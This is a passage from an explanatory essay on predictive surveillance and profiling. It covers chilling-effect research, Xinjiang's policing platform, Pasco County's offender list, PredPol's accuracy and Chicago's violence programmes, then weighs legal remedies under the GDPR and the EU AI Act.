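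The true effect was probably smaller. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by 15% at the same time, so Penney attributes only about 10 percentage points of the drop to fear of surveillance. He had no true control group, because the news could have reached anyone. But The Standard's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds* reported that a comparison group of articles about American security agencies lost far fewer readers. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism shortly before the revelations, in which case a return to normal interest could be mistaken for fear. An earlier study by Marthews and Tucker found that Google searches for sensitive terms fell by about 5%.

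It is also unclear how long the effect lasted. Penney's evidence for a lasting chill is a reversal in the trend, which appears only when he leaves out the Hamas article, though he had good reason to leave it out. Sören Preibusch, who studied searches on Bing and the use of privacy software, found that people changed their behaviour immediately but soon went back to their old habits.

PRISM had been running for years before June 2013, and views of the terrorism articles were rising during that time. Readers reacted to the news of surveillance, not to the surveillance itself, as both Rouvroy and de Laat would expect of people who know nothing about the monitoring. Once people knew, they seem to have become more cautious even though nobody had told them which articles were risky, which favours de Laat. But it is easy to guess that a spy agency might take an interest in people who read about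 dirty bombs. A better test of his theory is whether people also avoid harmless topics.

### Telling people that someone is collecting their data

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by choosing at random who hears about surveillance. Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026), in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, did this with 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland. They contacted each person 19 times over six weeks, each time randomly choosing whether to show them an account of how organisations collect and analyse people's data. They then asked how comfortable people felt searching for information, sharing opinions and disclosing personal details online. The topics were politics and everyday matters such as health, religion and dating.

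People felt less comfortable than usual about all three activities when they had read such an account. This supports de Laat better than the Wikipedia study does, because it covers topics that no spy agency would obviously care about. But if each account had a lasting effect, people who had read more of them over the six weeks should have been less comfortable than people who had read fewer, and they were not reliably so. That comparison is weak, though, because chance would have given most people a similar number of accounts. Festic and colleagues also measured how people said they felt, and someone can feel uneasy about a search and still make it.

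Earlier experiments reviewed by Festic and colleagues had mixed results. Stubenvoll and Binder taught 500 Austrian students about online data collection and found no significant effect on their behaviour. Stoycheff showed 540 Americans a website notice about either surveillance or the removal of content, and only the surveillance notice had a chilling effect. Strycharz and Segijn found that the effect of data collection for advertising depended on how the data was collected, and was more common in the United States than in the Netherlands. Daoust Braun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 898 Swiss internet users and found that those who noticed data collection more, and expected it to harm them, held back more, though this may be because cautious people are quicker to notice data collection.

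All of these people live in democracies, where a careless search seldom leads to a visit from the police. For *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, Karpa (2026) ran an experiment in Kazakhstan, where the government blocks websites and jails critics. In November 2023 he asked 5,025 people about sensitive topics, including Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Before they answered, he reminded some of them that the government might be able to see what they did online, told others that encryption would keep their answers confidential, and gave a control group neither message.

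Reminding people of surveillance reduced the share of sensitive questions they answered by 3.3 percentage points, while promising them encryption made no detectable difference. The control group already lived under heavy surveillance, so the 3.3 points measure the effect of one more reminder, not of the whole system. The effect was 6.1 points among people who regularly used foreign media and 0.9 points among everyone else. Karpa thinks this is because well-informed people have a better idea of which opinions are dangerous.

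This pattern supports Rouvroy's premise that people conform most when they understand the norm. If guesswork were the main cause, the less informed people should have been at least as cautious, though they may have had fewer critical opinions to hide. On the evidence so far, de Laat is right that people hold back when they learn that someone is profiling them, but most of the measured effects are small. Rouvroy is right that profiling has no such effect on people who don't know about it. But large organisations seldom keep their profiling entirely secret for long, so her argument applies to fewer people than it did when she made it.

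### Conforming to whom?

In a later book, *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2025) offers a broader theory. He argues that people often fall silent without deciding to, because they have evolved to follow their group when they feel threatened. Lawyers had usually assumed that people weigh the risk of punishment and decide to keep quiet. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, Penney said the chilling effect is stronger when people are being watched, are uncertain, face a personal threat, or face someone powerful.

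De Laat's argument is about uncertainty, but personal threats matter more for a prediction society. Penney thinks people react more strongly when they believe an agency has singled them out than when they hear about mass surveillance. A police officer who tells a woman that her name is on a list of likely offenders therefore has more influence over her than a newspaper article about data collection. Penney described American immigration officers telling demonstrators that they were now in a database of protesters. He thinks such a threat can work even if the database doesn't exist, so an institution can get the political benefit of prediction without making any predictions.

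Penney also expects people under threat to follow the group they identify with, which will not always make them more polite or moderate. A man whose friends admire abuse may become more abusive. If so, surveillance could make each group more uniform while driving groups further apart. The idea is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, since both moderation and extremism would fit it. Researchers would have to work out beforehand which group each person would follow. Chen (2026), in *Book review*, praises the theory but notes that most of its cases are American.

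### Acting on the list

The programmes below went further than making people uneasy, because officials acted, or considered acting, on forecasts about named individuals.

Police in Xinjiang, a largely Muslim region of China, used a data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. In *China's Algorithms of Repression*, Human Rights Watch (2019) reverse engineered the phone app that officials used with it. The system drew on data from checkpoints, identity cards, phones and officials' visits to people's homes. It flagged many lawful habits as suspicious, such as using a lot of electricity, avoiding the front door, or having WhatsApp on a phone. The rules visible in the app were often simple. For example, officials were supposed to investigate anyone driving a car registered to someone else.

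In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, according to a government bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. Officials sent 15,683 of them to detention camps, which they called education and training, and placed another 706 in criminal detention. No figure exists for the platform's accuracy, and mass detention made one almost impossible to calculate. Human Rights Watch later studied a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees and concluded that the authorities had held most of them for lawful, non-violent behaviour. The Chinese government said in December 2019 that everyone in the camps had graduated, but by then courts had given many people from the region long prison sentences.

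Xinjiang is the nearest thing to Leslie's prediction society, yet its police relied on crude rules and had enough power to detain almost everyone the rules picked out. They didn't need to read anyone's mood or calculate a reliable probability. The camps, which existed to change what people believed, also imposed discipline on a vast scale.

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, scored people on their criminal records, and analysts used the scores to draw up a list of likely offenders. People gained points for arrests even if prosecutors had dropped the charges. *Targeted*, a *Tampa Bay Times* investigation (2020), found that the programme had affected almost 1,000 people in five years, at least one in ten of them under 18. Deputies visited them repeatedly, often without evidence of any particular crime, and fined families for things like overgrown grass. In under five months, they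 went looking 21 times for a 15-year-old who had been caught stealing bicycles. A former deputy said the aim was to make people's lives miserable until they moved away or sued.

The newspaper found no sign that the visits reduced crime. Burglary and theft fell in Pasco, but they fell by similar amounts in neighbouring areas. Some residents sued, and in December 2024 the sheriff's office settled the case, admitted that it had violated their constitutional rights and paid them $105,000.

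In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch revealed that Britain's Ministry of Justice had been working on a "homicide prediction project", later renamed "sharing data to improve risk assessment". The project drew on police and government records of between 100,000 and 500,000 people. Statewatch said the data covered victims of crime and included information about mental health and self-harm. The ministry replied that it used only the records of people with convictions, and was researching whether better data could improve existing assessments of people on probation. The ministry did not report using the new model to make decisions about anyone.

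The invented city's problem would be extreme for such a model because murder is so rare. England and Wales have roughly 550 homicides a year among 60 million people, or about one for every 110,000. If a model could pick out people 100 times as likely as average to kill, about one in 1,100 of them would do so in the following year.

### Where the figure of under 1% comes from

Rehak writes that some police predictions were correct in less than 1% of cases. Critics often repeat this figure without its context. It almost certainly comes from *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes*, which Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu published with The Markup and *Wired* in 2023. They obtained 23,631 predictions that PredPol, renamed Geolitica by 2023, had made for the police of Plainfield, New Jersey, between February and December 2018. Each prediction specified a type of crime, a police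 shift and a square about 150 metres across. Fewer than 100 predictions, or under 0.5%, matched a later report of that type of crime.

Patrols preventing the predicted crimes can't explain the low accuracy, because a Plainfield police captain told the reporters that officers had hardly used the predictions. But the accuracy figure covers only places in one city over ten months, so it can't be used to judge lists of people. It also has to be compared with chance. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or roughly 670 squares of the size used in the predictions. If one crime of the right type happened somewhere in the city during every shift, a square chosen at random would be correct about 0.15% of the time. Predictions that were correct 0.4% of the time would then be nearly three times better than chance, but almost useless to an officer, who would have to sit through an average of 250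 shifts to be present for one crime.

### The attacker nobody can predict

In *The Moralisation of Predictivity in the Age of Data-Driven Surveillance*, Hong (2020) explains why failures like this often increase the demand for prediction. His main example is the "lone wolf", a terrorist who acts without an organisation and so leaves little for police to find. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials argued that terrorism had become radically unpredictable, and used that claim to justify collecting everyone's data.

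Each new attack seems to support the case for collecting more data. After the Boston bombing, journalists and officials searched the attackers' lives, found what looked like warning signs, and asked why nobody had acted on them. Like Foucault's court psychiatrists, they were working backwards from a known culprit. No outcome can count against the argument, because if an attack happens, the agency needed more data, and if none happens, the data must be working. Hong sums up the assumption as "what needs to be predicted surely can be".

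In practice, a search that might include anybody narrows to people officials already distrust. Hong describes a leaked FBI questionnaire for assessing suspects that included questions about weak signs such as playing paintball or converting to a new religion. The imaginary lone wolves on an internal NSA slide had insulting Muslim names, although the phrase "lone wolf" comes from American white supremacists of the 1990s.

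Weak signs do not justify an arrest, so agents may try to produce stronger ones. In the case of Sami Osmakac, undercover FBI agents and informants gave him money, supplied fake weapons for him to buy with it, and trained him to use them. They arrested him once he had done enough to support a charge. The agents called this a "Hollywood ending". A sting can reveal a willingness to kill, and Osmakac did go along with the plan. But the agents had supplied so much of it that the arrest can't show what he would have done if they had left him alone.

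Criminologists call punishment or control that comes before an offence "pre-crime", a word from the Philip K. Dick story behind *Minority Report*. Kilis, Gundhus and Galis (2025), in *Prediction*, review this work, which is most useful for separating two justifications for acting early. Lucia Zedner points out that acting on a calculated risk assumes reliable data and objective criteria. Jude McCulloch and Dean Wilson describe officials who instead imagine a catastrophe and feel morally obliged to prevent it. The British homicide project's forecasts could fail a test because they rest on calculated risk, but no test can show that someone was wrong to worry about an imagined catastrophe such as a lone-wolf attack.

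Some of this scholarship overstates how far the change has gone. The publisher of *The Pre-Crime Society* describes the criminalisation of everyday life as "guaranteed". That is close to the truth in Xinjiang, but Galis, Gundhus and Vradis (2025), in *Critical Perspectives on Predictive Policing*, observe that predictive policing has been going out of fashion as a concept for a decade. Police interest has partly moved to platforms that join up many databases, such as Denmark's POL-INTEL, a local version of software from the American company Palantir. Police can use these platforms to investigate crimes that have already happened, so their spread isn't proof of pre-crime, but the platforms do make it easier to draw up a list of suspects later.

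### The case for acting early

If a city can tell who is likely to be shot, doing nothing is also a choice. In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, Sara Heller and colleagues (2022) used police records to identify the 500 people in Chicago at the highest risk of being shot. Almost 13% of them were shot within 18 months, about 130 times the city's average rate. Most of the 500 were not shot, but offering those people help would do them little harm.

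A Chicago programme called READI offered men at high risk of involvement in shootings 18 months of paid work and cognitive behavioural therapy. Monica Bhatt and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 2,456 men either to receive the offer or not. The offer made no clear difference to a combined measure of serious violence. Arrests for shootings and homicides were 65% lower among men who received it, but the researchers could not rule out chance after adjusting for the number of outcomes they had tested. The effect was clearer among men whom outreach workers had recommended. Those workers knew the men and seem to have been better than the algorithm at identifying people the programme could help.

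Police in the same city used a forecast called the heat list to decide whom to watch. Jessica Saunders and colleagues (2016) found that people on an early version were no less likely to be shot than similar people who weren't on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. READI instead used its forecast to decide whom to help, and a man could turn down the offer.

Forecasts about places have a stronger record, at least when they are simple. Anthony Braga and colleagues (2019) reviewed 65 studies of hot spots policing and found that it usually reduced crime and that nearby areas were more likely to benefit than to suffer. PredPol's founders reported that patrols following their software's forecasts in Los Angeles reduced crime by about 7%. A trial of a different system in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no significant reduction.

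None of this evidence supports predicting dissent. Nearly everybody agrees that a shooting is bad, and a hospital can confirm that it happened. A model of "unrest" also needs a defined outcome to predict, and whoever defines it decides whether a strike or a vigil counts. The model would be used to find the same people who might object to that definition.

### Prevented, deterred or displaced?

Heavy surveillance hasn't put an end to protest. By 2022 Kazakhstan required people to register their SIM cards under their own names, and in 2019 it had briefly made them install a certificate that let the state read encrypted web traffic. As Karpa recounts, mass protests still broke out there in January 2022, on a scale the country had never seen. The government ended them with arrests and gunfire, and hundreds died. That November, crowds in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to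 protest pandemic controls. Police reportedly used phone data and face recognition to find some of them afterwards. Identifying these protesters made them easier to punish, even though prediction hadn't kept them at home.

Surveillance can still reduce how often people protest. In *AI-tocracy*, Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023) compared Chinese police purchases of face-recognition systems with records of local unrest. Police bought more systems after unrest. In conditions that usually bring people onto the streets, such as good weather, places that had bought more systems then had fewer protests than other places. The study can't distinguish people who stayed away out of fear from people whom police had stopped beforehand. But face recognition mostly identifies people, and Chinese police make sure people know they have it, so deterrence through fear, which Bentham would have recognised,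 is probably a large part of the explanation.

Other people change how they dissent. After the Snowden revelations, searches rose on DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) recounts that when Hong Kong's national security law came in, some Twitter users deleted old posts or whole accounts and moved away from political subjects. But Mak and colleagues surveyed 504 Hong Kong residents before and after the law and found no direct chilling effect on political expression on Facebook. Opponents of the government feared the law more, took more care over their privacy, and were then more politically active. A researcher who counted only public posts could wrongly conclude that these opponents had stopped speaking out.

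Not everyone can adapt in this way. De Laat notes that a person who learns the warning signs can stop using cash or wearing a Palestinian scarf, but a Muslim of Middle Eastern appearance can't change the traits that draw suspicion. In Xinjiang, where having WhatsApp or a relative abroad could count against someone, hiding one's opinions gave little protection. The police there did prevent dissent, but they did it by locking up huge numbers of people who might never have dissented.

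Elsewhere, deterrence and displacement explain more than prevention does, and both make dissent harder to predict. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* uses a mathematical model of people deciding how openly to disagree. When surveillance is perfect, their choice depends only on how bold they are, not on how strongly they disagree. The government then hears from a few defiant people and learns little about everyone else. A predictive model trained on what people say in public would have the same weakness, because it would classify people who are afraid to speak as satisfied.

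## What could protect people from rule by prediction?

A model makes an error when it classifies frightened people as satisfied, and many privacy laws offer a remedy when an organisation holds wrong information about someone. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask to see their records and have errors corrected, but this works much better for records of the past than for forecasts.

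### Why correcting the data is not enough

The loan applicant from the first section had a predicted default risk of 8%, and her lender refused everyone above 5%. As Hildebrandt notes in her review for Jotwell, information doesn't have to be true to count as personal data under the GDPR, so the applicant can ask for the 8% as well as the records behind it. Suppose she finds that a payment she made was recorded as missed. The lender corrects the error, her predicted risk falls to 6%, and the lender refuses her again. Her records are now accurate, and without a loan to repay, she can't show that the 6% is wrong.

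The fishing crews had no errors in their records to correct. If a lender causes defaults by charging more to people it distrusts, later records will support its forecast. Matsumi and Solove conclude in *The Prediction Society* that rights of correction, duties of accuracy and discrimination law can't deal with such problems. Solove argues more generally in *The Limitations of Privacy Rights* that lawmakers expect individual rights to do far more than they can. A right is no use to people who don't know they need it, such as the man whose lender never told him about its cheapest offer.

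The right to see one's data is still worth having because it can reveal that a prediction exists. Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that Uber drivers used requests for their data to defend their rights as workers. But a driver who learns how the company rates him still needs grounds to object to the rating.

### Expiry dates and ways to escape

Matsumi and Solove want the law to treat predictions separately from other inferences. According to Hildebrandt, they asked legislatures in their draft to set standards for training data, adapt the rules to each context, and require both scientific tests of predictive systems and the kind of evaluation practised in the humanities. They also suggested giving predictions an expiry date and giving people a way to "escape" the consequences of predictions that nobody can verify.

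Compulsory tests would get rid of systems that don't work, which might include much of the software marketed as able to read character from faces. They wouldn't stop anyone from using an accurate forecast to make a person's decision for them. They would also be hard to carry out where acting on a forecast prevents anyone from finding out whether it was right.

An expiry date on predictions would help people whose circumstances have changed. American law already removes most missed payments from credit reports after seven years, but that limit applies to the record rather than to forecasts made from it. The hiring company pymetrics came closer to an expiry date for forecasts by keeping an applicant's game results for 330 days, though that is a long time for a job seeker to have a bad score.

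Letting a forecast expire also does little if the next one uses evidence that the first produced. If the scores in Pasco County had lapsed after a year, any arrests that resulted from the deputies' visits would still have counted towards the next scores. The law would have to exclude that evidence too, which is difficult because some of the arrests may have been for real offences.

A small first loan might offer an escape. If the woman borrowed £500 and repaid it, she would show something about herself that other people's records could not, and the lender would learn something about applicants like her. A pre-emptive refusal prevents both. But people who expect to default have as much reason to ask for the small loan as people who expect to repay, so the lender would lose money on some of them and probably charge the others more. A defendant in jail would need a different escape, perhaps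 supervised release, and a mistake there could seriously harm someone else.

Matsumi and Solove accept that remedies for individuals can't solve a problem that affects a whole society. Hildebrandt agrees and doubts that the organisations making predictions will restrain themselves. She compares the attraction of algorithms to the Sirens' song, but says that tying oneself to the mast, as Odysseus did, is not enough and that other institutions need the power to stop these organisations.

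Solove has since taken a harder line, saying in his 2026 essay on TeachPrivacy that in most circumstances organisations should not use AI to predict human behaviour. He quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think better technology will never make people's social behaviour accurately predictable. A law would have to specify which circumstances Solove means, and European law has begun to do this.

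### Decisions made by software alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law that includes safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

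In December 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving unfavourable information about her from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. SCHUFA told her what her score was and roughly how it calculated scores, but it treated the weight given to each fact as a trade secret. It also argued that Article 22 didn't apply to it, because it only supplied information and lenders made the decisions. If the court had accepted that argument, neither company would have had to answer for the result, since the agency would say it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

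The ruling didn't outlaw credit scores, but left a German court to decide whether German law validly authorised them under the second exception. It does, however, make courts address the right question, which is how heavily the person with the final say relied on the score. In Loomis's case, the Wisconsin court was satisfied because the judge had the final say.

In February 2025 the same court ruled on what an organisation has to explain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of how the check had used the data, and that a complicated formula was not enough. It suggested that the credit agency could explain how far different data would have changed the result, a technique de Laat had mentioned for rejected applicants.

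These rules answer part of Rouvroy's complaint, because a woman with a gap in her payments can explain it to somebody who has to listen. They don't set out how that person should decide. The reviewer can hear her out, look at the 8% again and still refuse her. A rule like Cen and Raghavan's right to be an exception would make that refusal harder to justify. Article 22 also doesn't apply where an official gives the score some weight but genuinely decides for herself. It doesn't cover most advertising either, since not being shown an offer rarely counts as a significant effect. Police forces come under a separate directive.

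In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. Under the proposal, companies could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could then become the default in employment and credit, with human review becoming a formality. It also objected to giving companies new grounds to refuse, delay or charge for requests to see data, the kind of request the Uber drivers had made.

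The member states' governments seem to have had doubts as well. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that their first compromise draft dropped the proposal to weaken Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a further draft from May, again describes the article as giving people a right, though it seems to keep the point about decisions that a human could have made. The governments agreed on a negotiating position in October. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that they can't start negotiating with the European Parliament until it has its own position, which it expects to reach in February 2027. Article 22 therefore still applied in its original form in December 2026.

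### What the AI Act forbids

The EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR in two areas by banning certain predictions and inferences rather than only regulating their use. It forbids AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling the person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The ban doesn't apply to systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. The Act also forbids AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons.

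Both bans took effect in February 2025, and companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Use of AI | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Ranking residents by their risk of offending, from age, address and similar data alone | Banned |
| Helping detectives assess a suspect whom verifiable facts already link to a crime | Outside the ban |
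| Forecasting where burglaries will happen | Outside the ban |
| Estimating who is likely to be the victim of a crime | Permitted as "high-risk" |
| Reading anger in an employee's voice | Banned |
| Reading anger in a customer's voice | Permitted as "high-risk" |
| Detecting that a lorry driver is tired | Outside the ban, since the Act doesn't count tiredness as an emotion |

The word "solely" limits the first ban considerably, because a police force that added other evidence to a profile could argue that its forecast no longer rested on profiling alone. Pasco's list would be a borderline case in Europe, because it scored people on their criminal records, and the Act permits tools that assess past criminal behaviour if they meet the rules for high-risk systems. The invented city's model, which predicts arrests among people who have never been before a court, comes much closer to what the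 legislators wanted to stop.

The second ban covers most of the uses that worried Leslie in 2020, including software that monitors workers or measures whether pupils are paying attention. It does not cover shops, streets or borders, where companies and governments also want to read the faces of customers and travellers.

The Act classes many other predictive systems as high-risk, including those used for hiring, credit scoring and pricing life and health insurance. Their makers and users will have duties concerning data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were supposed to apply from August 2026, but Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that the compromise text of an amending law moved the date for this group of systems to 2 December 2027. Governments adopted that law on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council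 of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. So at the end of 2026 the bans are in force, but lenders and employers using these high-risk systems don't yet have to meet the requirements for them.

### Protecting everyone a model can reach

European law mostly protects people when an organisation holds their data or has made a decision about them. Mühlhoff thinks this misses the stage in between, when a company trains a model. In a passage quoted by the law blog barnoldlaw (2025), he points out that the GDPR doesn't restrict how companies process anonymised data or the predictive models they derive from it. A platform that recruits volunteers for a diabetes trial could therefore remove their names and use their data to build a model.

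He proposes protecting everyone a model can be applied to, including people who supplied none of its training data. He argues that companies should not be free to process large collections of anonymised data, because they can use them to build predictive models. He would also turn the rights of access, correction and deletion into collective rights, which affected groups or the whole community could exercise for the common good. A patients' organisation, for example, might demand to know which companies can estimate who has diabetes, and have the models deleted.

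This would stop a harm that individual consent can't. It fits Mühlhoff's argument in his book that users of digital media are involuntarily complicit in systems that harm others and can meet their responsibility only through political action.

But collective rights need a group that can use them. People with diabetes have organisations, and the fishing crews might organise too. The cellist, however, has nothing in common with the other people her bank or a security agency flags, apart from being flagged. A model can group thousands of strangers without any of them knowing. The restrictions on anonymised data would also affect useful research, such as the Dutch contest on predicting births.

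In *The Means of Prediction*, the economist Kasy argues that AI systems pursue the objectives their owners choose, so the real conflict is between the people who control the machines and everyone else. He wants democratic control over what prediction requires, above all data and computing power. This would give people a say in the choice of target variable and threshold, which comes before any question of accuracy. If borrowers had a say in the lender's 5% threshold, they might prefer 10% and slightly higher interest for everyone.

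They might also prefer to keep the threshold where it is and pay less. Democratic control gives power to majorities, and most of the people harmed by prediction in the earlier sections belonged to small minorities. Voters in Pasco County, Florida, elect their sheriff, but the sheriff's office still ran its programme for years, and lawsuits did more than elections to help the families there.

Leslie wants the public to debate whether to use a technology such as facial recognition before anyone deploys it. Once a system is running, people tend to argue about its error rate, and a vendor can answer them by reducing it. A debate beforehand can still end in a decision not to have the system. Deliberation can also work after deployment, as in Portland, where the city banned scanners that the Jacksons shops had already installed. By then, though, the company had scanned customers who had no say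 in it.

Public debate is less effective against prediction than against cameras, because a council can see a camera go up but may not notice when an agency uses records it has held for years to train a new model. Public debate offers no protection in a place like Xinjiang, where the government controls it as well as the police.

### Slower decisions and better preparation

Rouvroy defends legal process partly because it is slow. A court has to stop, hear people describe in their own words what happened, and give reasons that others can dispute. She values the delay itself because it gives the person time to answer and the public time to notice that a rule is in dispute.

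The Austrian phone contract shows both the drawback and the value of slow process. The European court took nearly three years to rule on the refusal of a €10-a-month contract, far too long for someone who just needs a phone. But the ruling applies throughout the EU, and a customer service department would never have produced it. Most people who lose a loan or a job can't wait that long or pay a lawyer, so slow process protects them mainly through rulings won by the few who can. It does nothing for people who never learn of the decision. Delay can also do harm itself, as when a defendant waits in jail.

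Véliz wants people to rely less on prediction and more on preparation. On StationLM's podcast page *Are We Too Obsessed With AI Predictions?*, she calls uncertainty "good news" because people can still influence a future that nobody has written. A school can offer tutoring to any pupil who asks for it, without knowing who will struggle. Unemployment insurance similarly pays people who lose their jobs, and nobody has to predict who they will be.

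Preparation of this kind avoids most of the problems that predictions cause, because the school flags nobody and makes no forecast that could become self-fulfilling. It would also reduce the demand for data. In a passage quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics site at the University of Texas, Véliz argues that if we weren't trying to predict people's lives, we would be less interested in watching them. She is objecting to forecasts about individuals. The school still needs to estimate roughly how many pupils will want a tutor, but it can do that from last year's numbers.

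However, preparing for everyone costs more than helping a chosen few. Chicago's READI programme could not have offered paid work and therapy to the whole city. Some decisions also have to be made no matter how well people prepare. A lender with money for one more loan has to choose between two applicants, and a judge has to decide tonight whether to release a man.

### What would restrictions cost?

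The best argument for predictive systems is that a judge or lender without a model will still make a forecast, and probably a worse one. Rona-Tas (2020), a sociologist critical of predictive algorithms, accepts psychologists' finding that algorithms predict better than people do. The evidence is old and fairly consistent. Grove and colleagues (2000) reviewed 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about health and behaviour with those made by formulas or other mechanical rules. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. The two did about equally well in many studies, and the experts were clearly better in only a small minority.

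A formula is also easier to check. An auditor can run it on 10,000 old cases and see which people it fails, as researchers did with pymetrics. Nobody can do that with a bank manager, who may not know why he distrusts an applicant and may decide the same case differently later in the day. On this view, critics compare algorithms with idealized human decision-makers.

Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reply that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms can't handle. They also argue that algorithms' reliance on what can be quantified changes the decision itself. A risk score helps a judge estimate whether a man will reoffend, but she must also consider what he deserves. The reply is strong for sentencing, where a formula can predict more accurately than a judge and still not settle what sentence is deserved. It is weaker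 for loans. Most borrowers would like a loan officer to consider their circumstances, but the officer may sympathise less with applicants who don't remind him of himself.

Solove and Matsumi add that people often review the output of algorithms badly. If so, this also counts against the European remedy, because Article 22 relies on human review to correct mistakes. Review adds nothing if the reviewer always defers to the score, and it makes decisions worse if the reviewer overrules the score at random. It makes most sense when the reviewer has information that the model lacks, as Chicago's outreach workers apparently had about the men they recommended.

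The defenders' argument also applies only where someone has to make a forecast, as judges do when they decide on bail. In Pasco nobody had to predict which teenagers would steal, because the police could wait for a theft and then investigate it.

Even so, a general ban on predicting what people will do would prevent some useful forecasts. Chicago could not have listed the 500 people most likely to be shot, and schools could not look for pupils about to drop out. A narrower rule could restrict forecasts used to refuse or punish people, and allow those used to offer them something they can turn down. It would have stopped Pasco's visits but allowed Chicago's job offers. It would also stop lenders from refusing anyone because of a forecast. They would probably respond by raising interest rates for everyone or asking for collateral, which the woman with the 8% risk may not have.
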